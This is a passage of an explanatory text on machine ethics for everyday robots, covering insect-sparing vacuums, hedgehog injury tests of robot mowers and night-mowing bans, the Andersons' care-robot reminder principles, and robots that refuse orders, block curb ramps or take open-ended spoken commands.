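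A designer could settle the matter with a rule that the robot deletes every image with a person in it. That would be operational morality, and it would have kept the pictures of the woman and the child from reaching a labeler. But engineers usually need pictures of people to make a robot better at recognizing them, so the rule would make it harder to improve the perception it depends on. They could use pictures from volunteers who know that strangers will look at them, but that would cost more than collecting whatever the robots record.

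## Robot vacuum cleaners, lawn mowers and the animals in their way

A robot vacuum cleaner sucks up beetles and spiders along with the crumbs. According to Ordo Socialis' *Roboterethik*, a German text on robot ethics, whether to kill an insect for a clean floor is a basic moral question that ordinary robot vacuums cannot decide. In 2014 Oliver Bendel, who works on machine ethics at the FHNW School of Business in Switzerland, designed one that would be able to, and named it LADYBIRD after the insect it would spare.

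### LADYBIRD's decision tree

A decision tree is a series of questions, usually with yes or no answers, in which each answer leads to another question or to an action. Bendel, in *Annotated Decision Trees for Simple Moral Machines*, adds numbered comments that record why the designer included each question. Moral comments are obligatory, and others can deal with cost or safe operation. Bendel (2017), in *LADYBIRD*, applies the method to vacuuming. With the reasons he gives in the two papers, the tree runs roughly like this:

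1. Is there anything in the robot's path? If not, it keeps vacuuming. Bendel treats an empty floor as routine and anything else as an exception that needs thought.
2. Is it an animal? If not, other factors decide what happens, and the robot might also spare a dropped ring. If it is, the moral assumption is that people shouldn't hurt or kill animals, especially harmless and useful ones.
3. How big is it? The robot doesn't have to shut down for a cat, because a cat is too big to get sucked in. Small animals lead to the next question.
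4. What kind of animal is it? The robot stops for a ladybird, which eats aphids and which many people like. It makes an exception for spiders, woodlice and flies, because some owners want to get rid of them.

At the third question, a person lying on the floor and the old woman with the walking frame take the same branch as the cat, because all of them are too big to be sucked in. That is fine when the tree deals only with suction, but the tree would be a poor guide to the robot's behaviour as a whole.

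Bendel admits that vacuuming up spiders contradicts the animal-friendly aim. He calls his moral assumptions crude and thinks buyers needn't share them, since manufacturers could sell devices with different rules. The German ethics commission's Rule 9 prohibits cars from sorting people by personal features in a dilemma, whereas LADYBIRD's last question sorts animals by species. Bendel thinks such sorting is much less problematic with animals, and most people would probably agree.

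*Das LADYBIRD-Projekt* (Bendel, 2019) describes a prototype that three students built in 2017. They assembled a small mobile robot from ready-made modules, adapted the decision tree and wrote its rules in Java. The robot could recognize ladybirds or similar objects and paused its work when it detected one.

Bendel had proposed detecting ladybirds with a combination of color sensors that look for red or yellow, pattern recognition that measures the spots, and image recognition that identifies the whole animal. He combined them because a piece of pizza can also be red with spots. *Toward animal-friendly robots* (2018), a summary from the publisher De Gruyter, mentions only coloring, and adds that the robot stopped vacuuming until the insect had moved on. A robot that mistook pizza for a ladybird and followed this rule strictly could wait until its battery ran out. A time limit would prevent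 this, and Bendel does write that the robot should stop only for a while.

Huber's lecture slides *Ethik für künstliche intelligente Systeme* (2021), which draw on the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn, give a robot vacuum that doesn't kill as an example of an explicit ethical agent. LADYBIRD probably isn't one in Moor's sense. Its moral assumptions are in the comments, which help developers justify the rules and could also go into the manual. The robot needs only the rule "stop for a ladybird" and would behave the same way if someone deleted every comment. Bendel says that when he writes of robots deciding, he means that they select one of the options given to them, neither freely nor consciously.

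### Running mowers into dead hedgehogs

Hedgehogs look for food on lawns at night, when some owners run their robot mowers. Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2021), in *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, tested 18 models on 70 hedgehogs that had died in Danish rehabilitation centers. The carcasses ranged from dependent young under 200 g to adults over 1 kg.

The researchers usually started the mower 3 m from the carcass, so that it would reach full speed with its blades running. They placed the carcasses in three positions: on the side with the back to the mower, like a curled-up hedgehog; on the side with the belly to the mower; and upright, facing the mower. Testing one carcass from each of four weight classes in each position made 12 tests per mower and 216 in all.

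No mower detected a hedgehog carcass without touching it. Many nudged the carcass or flipped it over and then turned away. Others drove onto it. Sometimes the carcass lifted the front of the mower, and a compulsory safety mechanism stopped the blades before they broke the skin. In other cases the blades caused injuries ranging from small punctures to a partial decapitation. Gardena's Sileno Life did no damage in its 10 counted tests, while Honda's Miimo HRM 3000 injured the carcass in 8 of 9.

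None of the mowers detected the youngest hedgehogs. In 36 of the 54 tests with these hedgehogs, the mower passed over the animal without visibly injuring it, because it was small enough to fit under the blades. But the researchers had set every mower to its highest cutting height, so a lower setting might injure more of them.

The next table leaves out those 36 tests and shows how often the blades injured the carcass in the other 180.

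| Feature | Injuries with it | Injuries without it |
|---|---|---|
| Pivoting blades, which fold away when they hit something hard | 18 of 130 (14%) | 27 of 50 (54%) |
| Skid plate, which shields the blades | 1 of 38 (3%) | 44 of 142 (31%) |
| Ultrasonic sensor | 5 of 39 (13%) | 40 of 141 (28%) |
| Camera | 3 of 11 (27%) | 42 of 169 (25%) |

All four mowers with skid plates were Husqvarna models with pivoting blades, so something else about those models may explain their impressive figures. The mowers with ultrasonic sensors also all had pivoting blades, and Rasmussen and colleagues think the blades may explain the difference. Only one model had a camera.

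In a second round of tests, described in *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs (Erinaceus europaeus)*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023) tried 19 mower models on hedgehog carcasses weighing 250 to 600 g, placed in six positions. Most of the tests took place on a coconut mat in a test hall at Husqvarna's headquarters. The researchers had offered to include every manufacturer's products, but only Husqvarna and Stihl supplied mowers. One mower turned away before reaching the carcass, but drove onto it when the test was repeated. The researchers suspect it had detected a camera in the background the first time.

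This time no technical feature, including the type of blade, had a clear effect on injuries. That doesn't rule out an effect of blade type, because the analysis covered only hedgehogs whose height the researchers had measured, which excluded the whole first round, and just 2 of the 19 models in the second round had fixed blades. However, the first analysis counted repeated tests of one mower as independent evidence, which makes a difference between designs look more certain than it is. The risk of injury rose with the hedgehog's height up to about 7 cm and then fell, presumably because a taller animal bumps against the front of the mower instead of slipping underneath.

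### A proposed safety test

Rasmussen and colleagues used these results to design a standard test with two dummies. One represents a young hedgehog, 7 cm high and under 400 g, and the other an adult, at least 10 cm high and over 600 g. The mower runs into each dummy 60 times: 20 times head-on, 20 with the dummy turned to the right and 20 with it turned to the left. A mower that damages a dummy even once fails. To be labelled safe for hedgehogs, a mower must do no worse than nudge or flip the dummy in all 120 runs. One that drives onto a dummy without damaging it doesn't fail, but it can't carry the label.

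If a mower has a probability $p$ of injuring a hedgehog in each collision, its chance of getting through the test without an injury is

$$(1-p)^{120}.$$

The test would catch almost every mower that injures one hedgehog in 20, since such a mower has only about a 0.2% chance of passing. It would miss some less dangerous mowers, because one that injures one hedgehog in 100 has about a 30% chance of passing.

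Collision tests with carcasses and dummies show what a mower does to a hedgehog it hits, but not how often it hits one, because live hedgehogs can run away. Hedgehogs can cover up to 50 m in a minute, and Husqvarna's mowers have top speeds of between 21 and 39 m a minute. In trials with live hedgehogs and a disarmed mower, Rasmussen's team found that the animals tended either to run away or to stand upright facing the mower, head-on or at an angle, although news reports often explain the danger by saying that hedgehogs curl up and don't flee.

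### What the injury records show

According to *47 % der verletzten Igel sterben*, a German consumer guide from SmartHome Kompass, the Leibniz Institute for Zoo and Wildlife Research counted 370 reported cut injuries to hedgehogs from robot mowers in 16 months. Of these hedgehogs, 47% (about 174) died.

The cause of injury is the least reliable part of such records, because hardly anyone sees the accident and whoever finds the hedgehog has to guess what cut it. *Facing Danger*, a study of how live hedgehogs react to mowers, attributes most injuries seen in rehabilitation centers to garden tools, netting or predators, so some of the 370 cuts may have come from a grass trimmer or a dog.

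The count could also be far too low. Rasmussen and colleagues point out that hedgehogs are elusive even when they are in pain, so some injured ones will die without anyone finding them. The 47% likewise covers only animals that people found and reported. The Austrian news report *Todesfalle Mähroboter* (5min.at) repeats the figure under a heading that says injured hedgehogs mostly die, which is wrong even for the reported cases.

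Hedgehogs are declining in several European countries, and the records can't show how much of the decline is due to mowers, since traffic, habitat loss and a shortage of insects also kill them. Mower injuries are worth preventing whatever their share of the decline, because some mowers can cut a hedgehog open while others on sale at the same time mostly don't, and prevention costs little.

### Better detectors and the cost of a false alarm

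Four of Bendel's students built a mower prototype called HAPPY HEDGEHOG between June 2019 and January 2020. *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, a post on the website Robophilosophy with the same title as the first hedgehog study, describes the prototype. The mower finds warm objects with a thermal camera, then examines them using image recognition, which the students trained on hundreds of photographs, and stops if it recognizes a hedgehog. A lamp on top provides light at night.

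This order makes sense because the two sensors make different mistakes. Image recognition might confuse a hedgehog with a pine cone, but the thermal camera can rule out the pine cone because it is no warmer than the lawn. Hedgehogs and kittens are hard to tell apart by heat but easier to distinguish in a photograph. The team's statement that the prototype identifies hedgehogs "quite accurately" is encouraging but isn't an independent test. The design would miss toads and slowworms, which mowers also injure, because their bodies are about as warm as the grass.

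Manufacturers are also adding detection systems to robot mowers. SmartHome Kompass reports that eufy showed a mower with thermal detection at the IFA trade fair in September 2026. *Mähroboter*, an April 2026 article on the technology site ifun, lists camera and sensor systems from eufy, MOVA and Segway that are supposed to recognize animals or obstacles, but says their reliability is disputed.

A more sensitive detector misses fewer hedgehogs but raises more false alarms. As with the automatic ambulance line, the right threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If running over a hedgehog is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary detour, the mower should turn away whenever the probability of a hedgehog is above about 0.1%.

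What a robot mower does when it detects a hedgehog matters at least as much as how good its sensors are. In an invented example, a mower comes across 1,000 other objects for every hedgehog and mistakes 5% of them for one, which gives 50 false alarms per hedgehog. If it steers around the object and loses 20 seconds each time, it loses about 17 minutes of mowing in total. If it stops until its owner restarts it, she has to walk out to the lawn 50 times for nothing, and she will probably turn the detector off long before it saves a hedgehog.

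Stopping for animals is easier for mowers than for cars, because a car that brakes hard for a hedgehog can cause a rear-end crash. Bendel therefore wants driver assistance systems to consider the vehicles behind. His decision tree for cars leaves out insects, because braking for them would make driving nearly useless.

### Guards and night bans

Guards don't depend on object recognition. Pivoting blades fold away from a hedgehog just as they do from a stone, even in the dark. Rasmussen and colleagues' first study supports using pivoting blades and skid plates, though for the reasons above it doesn't prove that either is enough. Guards also have to be built in before a mower is sold, so they do little about the millions of machines already in gardens.

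A ban on night mowing needs no sensor, so it works for both old and new machines. It protects toads as well as hedgehogs. Its main weakness is that it doesn't protect animals during the day, when some hedgehogs are active and mowers can also hit fledglings and young hares. Rasmussen and colleagues recommend mowing only in daylight and checking the lawn first.

A ban is also hard to enforce, since nobody patrols private gardens at night. Banned hours that depend on the sun cause a further problem. In Hesse, the sun sets at about 9:40 p.m. in late June and 7:20 p.m. in late September, so a mower programmed to finish at 8 p.m. may comply with a sunset rule in June but break it in September.

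For now, keeping mowers docked at night is probably the most dependable of the three remedies, with a guard for daytime mowing. Detectors may eventually do better than both, but buyers can't yet tell which ones work.

### The rules in late 2026

Rules on robot mowers vary locally in Germany. n-tv's *Schutz für Igel* (2026) reported in August on bans in Hesse. WNOZ's *Nachtfahrverbot für Mähroboter soll Igel schützen* lists the cities of Marburg and Hanau and the districts of Gießen and Kassel, where owners may not run a robot mower from half an hour before sunset to half an hour after sunrise. 5min.at lists bans in Cologne, Leipzig, Düsseldorf, Bremen and Mainz, and Mittelrhein-Tageblatt's *Igelschutz* adds restrictions in Augsburg and Bayreuth.

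Other districts have been more hesitant. Ludwigsburg only asks owners to switch their mowers off in the evening and at night, according to *Landratsamt Ludwigsburg* (Ludwigsburger Kreiszeitung, September 2026). In the summer, Ortenau was considering a local ban but hoped for a national one, according to *Igel gegen Mähroboter* (Schwarzwälder Bote).

Draft legislation had included a national rule, but it failed when the previous German government collapsed. In 2026 the German Association of Cities and twelve animal and nature organizations called for one again. The Greens then put a motion to the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, that would move the duty from owners to manufacturers. *Nachtfahrverbot für Mähroboter*, a report on the site iphone-ticker, describes the motion's main demands: a built-in night lock on new mowers from 2027 that owners can't override, free software updates for suitable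 older ones, and a compulsory hedgehog test by 2030. The night lock would also solve the problem of sunset times changing through the year.

Neighboring countries have made no more progress. Austrian campaigners were still petitioning for a national rule in April 2026. In November, the government of the Swiss canton of Bern rejected a night ban in favor of public education and more natural gardens, but Tierwelt's *Mähroboter und Igel* (2026) reports that the cantonal parliament has the final say.

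Product standards are further behind. The European standard for robot mowers includes the mechanism that stops the blades when something lifts the machine, but this protected only some of the hedgehog carcasses used in tests. Rasmussen and colleagues want their dummy test added to the standard, but in 2023 the test still needed validation. The Greens stated in their May 2026 motion that there was no uniform standard for hedgehog safety, so a mower described as "hedgehog-friendly" has passed only whatever test its maker chose.

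### A safety feature or a moral decision

In *Passive, Active, and Proactive Systems and Machines for the Protection and Preservation*, Bendel (2022) counts LADYBIRD and HAPPY HEDGEHOG as moral machines because their designers modified ordinary machines to avoid harming animals. By that definition, a mower with a good skid plate would seem to qualify too, although it can't tell a hedgehog from any other object.

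A mower with only a skid plate doesn't meet the four conditions for a moral decision because it doesn't detect what makes its options different. HAPPY HEDGEHOG meets all four: it can stop or keep mowing, the hedgehog has a great deal at stake, the sensors detect the hedgehog, and the owner is asleep. LADYBIRD meets them only if a beetle has interests, which is much less certain. A mower kept in its dock by a night lock makes no moral decision because it has no options, yet it may protect more hedgehogs than either prototype.

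HAPPY HEDGEHOG's detector passes the test, but it is still a safety feature. It prevents an injury by following a fixed rule, much as an elevator door does, and the mower never has to weigh the hedgehog's safety against anything else. People make the moral choice when they decide which animals the rule covers. Someone decided that LADYBIRD should stop for ladybirds but vacuum up spiders. Someone who trains a mower only on photographs of hedgehogs has also decided to exclude toads, perhaps without thinking about it.

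Bendel argues that household machines don't need a universal ethics, because a vacuum cleaner can do what its owner would do. This is plausible for spiders in a living room, but an owner shouldn't decide alone whether her lawn mower may run over a hedgehog. German law prohibits injuring or killing hedgehogs, and a hedgehog crosses many gardens in a night, so an owner's indifference also affects other people's gardens.

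## Care robots, wheelchairs and other machines that assist people

Machines that help old, ill or disabled people run into harder conflicts than a mower that loses a few seconds of mowing to spare a hedgehog. The conflict is often between two interests of the same person. If a man refuses his pills, a robot may let him come to harm by leaving him alone, or wrong him by pestering him. Soft bumpers don't prevent either problem because neither involves a collision.

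Susan Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, have probably studied this example in more detail than anyone else. Their robot is only a prototype, but they published the scores and rules it uses, so readers can check how it reaches a decision.

### Putting numbers on three duties

The Andersons started with utilitarianism. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a program called Jeremy. For each action, the user estimates how much pleasure or displeasure it would bring each person, from 2 to −2, and how likely that is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). Jeremy multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the results and picks the action with the highest total. It does the arithmetic impartially, but choosing the highest total can justify killing one person to save five, which most ethicists reject.

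The Andersons turned instead to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several prima facie duties, each binding unless a stronger duty overrides it. For example, someone may break a trivial promise to prevent a serious injury. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty is stronger in a given case, but the Andersons wanted a procedure that a machine could follow.

They chose a common dilemma in medicine. A patient refuses a treatment, and a health worker can either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties are involved: to avoid harm, to benefit the patient, and to respect the patient's autonomy, which here means control over one's own care and not the engineering sense of the word. Each action gets a score for each duty:

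- Harm: from +2 if the action will probably prevent severe harm to −2 if it will probably allow severe harm.
- Benefit: from +2 if the action will probably improve the patient's life a lot to −2 if the other action would have done so.
- Respect for choice: −1 for trying again, +1 for accepting a refusal that isn't fully autonomous, and +2 for accepting one that is.

A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and is free of outside pressure and of things like pain or irrational fear.

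Anderson, Anderson and Armen trained MedEthEx, their medical ethics program, on four cases. They took the correct answers from the work of two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from their project's ethicist. The table lists the scores for harm, benefit and choice, in that order.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Try again | Accept | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic that would save his life, because of long-held religious beliefs | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
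| A drug that would ease the symptoms of a virus, because of a false rumor | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
| Safe surgery to remove a large growth from his face, because he is resigned to being an outcast | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

### Learning a principle from the cases

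MedEthEx learns by inductive logic programming, which looks for a rule that fits every example and no counterexample. The counterexamples are the same four cases with the wrong action marked as right. The program first subtracts the scores of one action from those of the other. It starts with a rule so general that any action is preferable to any other, then raises the minimum differences the rule requires until it excludes all the counterexamples. If this also excludes a correct case, the program adds an alternative clause to cover that case.

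The scores allow 18 cases (three levels of harm, three of benefit and two kinds of refusal). The learned rule covers all of them, including the 14 that the program never saw. Under this rule, a health worker should try again if the refusal isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any harm or lose a large benefit. The worker should therefore accept the refusal in all nine fully autonomous cases, even if the patient will die, but in only two of the other nine, where there is no harm and little or no benefit at stake.

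It might seem simpler to give each duty a weight, as the trajectory planner of Geisslinger and colleagues does with its principles for sharing out risk. Anderson and colleagues reject this because they think weights can't express how the duties interact. The table shows the problem. Let $w_H$, $w_B$ and $w_C$ be positive weights for harm, benefit and choice. To get the antibiotic case and the chemotherapy case right, we need

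$$3w_C > 4w_H + 4w_B \quad \text{and} \quad 2w_H + 2w_B > 2w_C.$$

So $w_C$ would have to be more than four-thirds of $w_H + w_B$ and also less than $w_H + w_B$, which is impossible.

But this result depends on the scale. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +8 instead of +2, weights of 2 for harm, 1 for benefit and 1.5 for choice would give the same answers as the learned rule in all 18 cases. Weights can therefore match the ethicists' answers, but only if a fully autonomous refusal counts for far more than the original scale allows. This is easier to see in the learned rule than in a list of weights.

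*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* rejects the whole approach and argues that a properly programmed machine may eventually have just one duty, to "satisfice expected welfare", which means to secure enough of it but not necessarily the most possible. A robot with this duty could still leave a patient alone when only a minor benefit is at stake. It is harder to see how it would respect the man's refusal of the antibiotic, unless acting on his beliefs counts as a large part of his welfare.

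### Reminding again or calling the doctor

The Andersons then put a version of the principle into Nao, a humanoid robot just under 2 feet tall. According to Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, Nao can find the patient, walk over with the medication, talk to the patient and e-mail an overseer, usually a doctor. The doctor first enters the time for taking the medication, the most harm that missing it could cause, how long that harm would take to develop, and the same two figures for the benefit.

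The robot uses these figures to calculate how the scores change over time. It waits to remind the patient until the principle favors reminding over waiting, because too many reminders fail to respect the patient's choice. If the patient refuses, the robot notifies the doctor only when the patient could be harmed or could lose a considerable benefit. If a dose can safely be three hours late, the robot has no reason to report a refusal in the first hour.

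The decision to notify is easiest to follow in numbers. Suppose a man refuses a pill that would make him slightly more comfortable. In the scoring that Anderson and Anderson, in *GENETH*, use for this dilemma, notifying the doctor scores 0 for harm, +1 for benefit and −1 for respecting his choice. Not notifying scores 0, −1 and +1. The difference is

$$(0, 1, -1) - (0, -1, 1) = (0, 2, -2).$$

Under the learned principle, the robot notifies the doctor if the difference is at least 1 for harm or at least 3 for benefit. Here the differences are 0 and 2, so the robot leaves him alone. If the pill would instead eliminate debilitating symptoms, the two benefit scores become +2 and −2, a difference of 4, and the robot notifies the doctor.

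At first, the scale for benefit had only one level in each direction, so the two pills had identical scores but opposite answers. The program treated this as a contradiction and prompted the user to either change an answer or find a difference between the cases. The user widened the scale. A patient who wouldn't respond caused another contradiction, which the user resolved by adding a duty to maintain interaction. The robot now notifies someone if a patient stays silent, even if only a small benefit is at stake. This seems sensible, since silence may mean the patient is ill.

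In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, Anderson and Anderson imagine a care robot's day in an assisted-living home. A resident who is busy talking puts off a medication that would make him more comfortable, and the robot accepts this and continues its rounds. By the time the robot reminds him again, he will soon be in a lot of pain without the medication. He ignores the reminder, so the robot explains the problem to him and then tells a nurse.

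### What the robot leaves out

The principle that MedEthEx learned depends on whether a patient's refusal is fully autonomous. The robot's version drops that condition and treats every patient as a competent adult. The robot would therefore report the man who refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds, whereas MedEthEx would accept his decision.

Reporting a refusal is much milder than overriding it, and a doctor can find out why the man refused. A robot that can't distinguish a considered refusal from a confused one should probably refer the question to the doctor. But if the man refuses every day for the same reason, the doctor will get the same report every day, and the man may feel that the robot is spying on him. A simple remedy would be to let the doctor record that the man has decided not to take this drug.

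The assumption of competence is also doubtful for the people most likely to need reminders. Mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking beyond normal aging, affects nearly 22% of Americans aged 65 and over, according to Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*. Someone with this condition may understand her treatment in the morning and be confused about it by evening. If the robot gives all her refusals the same score, it will give them too little weight in the morning or too much in the evening.

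The tests of the principles were small and involved no patients. In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about four kinds of dilemma, including medication reminders and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers (88%), and a majority agreed with it on every question. However, 60% of the questions were cases the program had learned from. One of the ethicists also worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Without her answers, agreement falls to 95 of 112 (85%).

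That is still a high rate, but it measures whether ethicists accept the program's answers to written cases, not whether a robot in someone's bedroom would correctly score what it sees and hears. Anderson and Anderson's suggestion that rewording the questions could improve the result is also a little worrying, because a real patient won't phrase a refusal to suit the program. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) tried out a later version of the robot in simulation and on a real machine. This version balances seven duties, and the additions include keeping commitments and staying charged.

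The Andersons think that machines shouldn't make decisions on which ethicists disagree. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of 48 such systems, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) object that not acting is also a moral choice. This is clearly true of the reminder robot. If it did nothing because ethicists disagreed about whether to report a patient's refusal, the patient would be in the same position as if those against reporting had won. The Andersons' restriction makes more sense as advice about which jobs to give a robot.

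### Predicting harm and stepping in

The reminder robot relies on a doctor to estimate harm. Alan Winfield wanted a robot to predict harm for itself, and in 2014 he, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu tested the idea with small wheeled robots. One ran an early version of the consequence engine that Winfield later used with a humanoid. Another stood in for a human. It couldn't detect the area of floor that represented a hole, and drove toward it.

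The robot with the consequence engine simulated its possible next moves about twice a second, along with what would then happen to the proxy human. If the simulation showed the proxy in the hole, the robot left its route and drove into the proxy's path. The proxy was programmed to avoid collisions, so it turned away from the robot and also from the hole. This worked reliably with one proxy.

The researchers then added a second proxy that was heading for the hole at the same time. In 14 of 33 trials, the robot saved neither. In the others it saved one, or occasionally both. The robot kept no record of which proxy it had set out to save, so a small change in their positions could make it turn toward the other one. It sometimes turned back and forth until it was too late to save either.

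With only 33 trials, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 59%. The robot would have done better by picking either proxy and sticking to its choice, so it didn't need a better moral principle. Requiring it to finish one rescue before starting another would probably prevent most of the failures, but would also keep it from switching when the other proxy became much easier to save.

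The single-proxy result may not carry over to people. An unsteady old man may not turn away when a robot drives in front of him, and he could fall over it. Even a perfect prediction of his path wouldn't show whether he wants to go there. Unlike the proxy, which had no reason to approach the hole, a person walking toward an icy garden step may have decided that the fresh air is worth the risk.

### When a robot should refuse an order

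People also lead robots into trouble by telling them what to do. Great Bend Tribune, a Kansas newspaper, asks what a robot should do if a child tells it to pour a hot drink on a younger sibling. Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz proposed in 2015 that a robot should check five conditions before it carries out an order:

1. Knowledge: does it know how to do this?
2. Capacity: is it physically able to?
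3. Priority and timing: can it do this now, given its other goals?
4. Social role: does its relationship to this person oblige it to obey?
5. Permissibility: would doing this violate a norm, such as the norm against hurting people?

A robot that checked only the first three might pour the drink, since it knows how to pour, has a working arm and isn't busy. It should refuse because of the last condition, and perhaps also because a child has no authority to give that order. Checking the conditions separately also lets the robot give the real reason for a refusal, so the user knows whether to move the cup ("I can't reach it") or ask someone else ("I'm not allowed to").

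Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated part of this with a Nao robot standing on a table. When a person told it to walk forward, it refused because nothing would support it beyond the edge. The person then promised to catch it, and it walked off the table into his hands. The robot was right to change its response when the facts changed, but it relied on the person's word. Someone who lied could have made it fall, and a child who said the drink was cold might get a robot to pour it.

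The permissibility check also works only if the robot can recognize that the drink would burn someone. Scheutz told the Great Bend Tribune that current robots have no notion of norms and don't know what they are doing.

Refusing can also wrong the person who gave the order, and the more that person depends on the machine, the stronger the justification for refusing has to be. An able-bodied man whose robot won't bring him a fourth glass of wine can pour it himself, but a woman who can't leave her bed has to go without.

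### A wheelchair at the top of the stairs

The user of a self-steering wheelchair might push the joystick toward a staircase because she misjudged the turn or because she intends to kill herself. She has an interest in staying alive and in deciding where she goes, and anyone on the stairs below has an interest in not being hit. The chair could carry on, slow down and warn her, stop until she confirms, or stop and call someone. At a brisk walking pace of 1.5 meters per second, a chair 3 meters from the top step gets there in two seconds, too little time for anyone else to decide what the chair should do.

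Anderson and Anderson studied a similar question in assisted driving, training their program on six cases in which a car might take control from its driver. The correct answer was to leave a driver alone if he moved into a clear lane to get around an object, and to take control if he was about to hit a person and hadn't braked. The learned principle lets the car take over whenever this does more to prevent imminent harm, whatever the driver wants. The same principle would stop the wheelchair. But none of the six drivers meant to get hurt, so the cases don't show what ethicists would say about a user who did.

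The wheelchair can stop at the edge without determining what its user intends. Pausing there is right if she made a mistake, and it gives her time to reconsider if she didn't. It also gives another person time to help, so the chair doesn't have to make the next decision.

It is less clear what should happen after the pause. If she can override the stop by holding down a button, she can still drive down the stairs, but without an override the chair will strand her whenever its sensors mistake a ramp or a dark doormat for a drop. Automatically calling a relative would help in an emergency, but doing so every time she passed the stairs would amount to surveillance. The best default is probably a stop that she can override after a short delay, with calls for help only if she has agreed to them beforehand or someone has good reason to think she is in danger. Some people will reasonably want a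 stricter setting for users with a known risk of suicide, but a sensor pointed at the floor can't detect which users those are.

### A secret told to a companion robot

The Great Bend Tribune also asks whether a companion robot should report a child's confidences to the parents or to its manufacturer. The child has an interest in privacy and in trusting whoever he talks to, but also in being safe. His parents are responsible for him and may need to know. The manufacturer may want to use the recording to improve its product, which is a much weaker reason for hearing it.

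The robot could keep the secret, encourage the boy to tell an adult, tell an adult itself, or say that it can't keep secrets. Unlike the wheelchair, it usually doesn't have to act immediately. If a boy says he broke a window or is afraid of a classmate, a person can decide the next day what to do.

When a robot asks a person to decide what to do about a secret, it reveals the secret to that person. Suppose a boy tells a household robot that his father hits him. A robot that refers all difficult matters to the account owner may report this to his father. Referring the decision to the owner works well when someone refuses a pill, but here it could put the boy in more danger, so the designers would have to arrange in advance for someone outside the family to handle such cases. That person would also get false alarms, for instance when a child retells the plot of a film, and investigating an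 innocent family does harm too.

The robot should at least not promise secrecy it can't provide. If it keeps recordings on a company's server, the boy's secret has already been shared before anyone considers his interests. If the robot tells him at the start what it passes on and to whom, he will probably tell it fewer secrets. That is a loss for a lonely child, but it is better than misleading him into confiding in it.

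### A delivery robot on the ramp

Delivery robots can block people's way. In October 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a busy street when she found a Starship Technologies robot standing on the ramp up to the pavement. The traffic light was about to change, so she forced her chair up the curb beside the ramp to get out of the road. The university temporarily suspended the robots.

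A robot waiting on a curb ramp can leave a wheelchair user exposed to traffic, because she may have no other way off the road. The problem is not limited to one company. In September 2025, a widely shared video from West Hollywood, California, showed a Serve Robotics delivery robot getting in the way of Mark Chaney, who uses a mobility scooter.

In Pittsburgh, Ackerman needed to get out of the road, while the customer and the company stood to lose only a few seconds. The robot could have backed up, moved aside on the pavement or crossed before the light changed, though moving near a wheelchair also carries some risk. A remote operator could perhaps have intervened if he was already watching, but he might well have been too late if the robot had to call him first.

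The Great Bend Tribune quotes Daniel Estrada, who teaches ethics at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, on the idea that people also have obligations toward machines, and gives a right to make deliveries on public streets as a possible example. Even someone who accepts this idea should agree that robots shouldn't wait on the ramp, because it is hard to see what a robot loses by waiting somewhere else.

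Designers could prevent most such cases by marking every ramp on the robot's map as a place where it must never wait. The robot would then keep ramps clear even if it failed to recognize a wheelchair, which would also help people with strollers or walking frames. A robot that broke down on a ramp would still block it, so the company would need someone nearby to move the robot.

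## Home robots that take open-ended orders

A company can mark every curb ramp on a delivery robot's map because it knows what the robot will be doing there. The designers of a home robot that takes spoken orders can't plan ahead in the same way. An owner who can name 100 objects, 20 things to do with them and 20 places to do them can give 40,000 one-step orders and 1.6 billion two-step ones. Nearly all of these are harmless or silly, but an order's safety can depend on who is in the home. For example, "Put the pills on the coffee table" is harmless unless a small grandchild is visiting.

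Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) discuss this kind of danger in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. Semantic safety means avoiding harm that depends on what objects and requests mean, not only on collision or force. Their examples include putting a soft toy on a hot stove and serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy, both of which a robot could do gently.

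A home robot that takes open-ended orders lacks most of the limits that keep a robot vacuum cleaner from causing harm. It can do far more things and see much more of the room. Its designers can make it soft and slow, but that is less reassuring once it can pick up a kettle, because it could still spill boiling water on someone.

### From a spoken order to a movement

Robots can attempt open-ended orders because of foundation models, large neural networks that companies train on huge amounts of text, images and video and then adapt to many uses. Google DeepMind released a set of them for robots, Gemini Robotics 2, in July 2026. As Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, and Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe it, the process has three main steps:

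1. A reasoning model takes in the camera's video and the owner's words and works out a series of actions.
2. It hands each action to a vision-language-action model, which turns the instruction and the camera images into commands for the motors.
3. While the robot moves, the reasoning model watches the video and judges whether the action has succeeded. It then goes on, tries again or stops.

Suppose a woman tells her home robot, "Take Dad his tea." Her father is asleep in an armchair beside a low table, and a toddler is playing on the carpet. A considerate person would wake him or leave the tea out of the toddler's reach.

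*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) divides a machine's moral decision into three stages, and the robot could go wrong at any of them. In moral evaluation, it identifies what matters about each option, such as that the tea is hot and the toddler can reach the table. In moral assessment, it sorts the options into permissible and impermissible. In the moral decision itself, it picks an option and carries it out.

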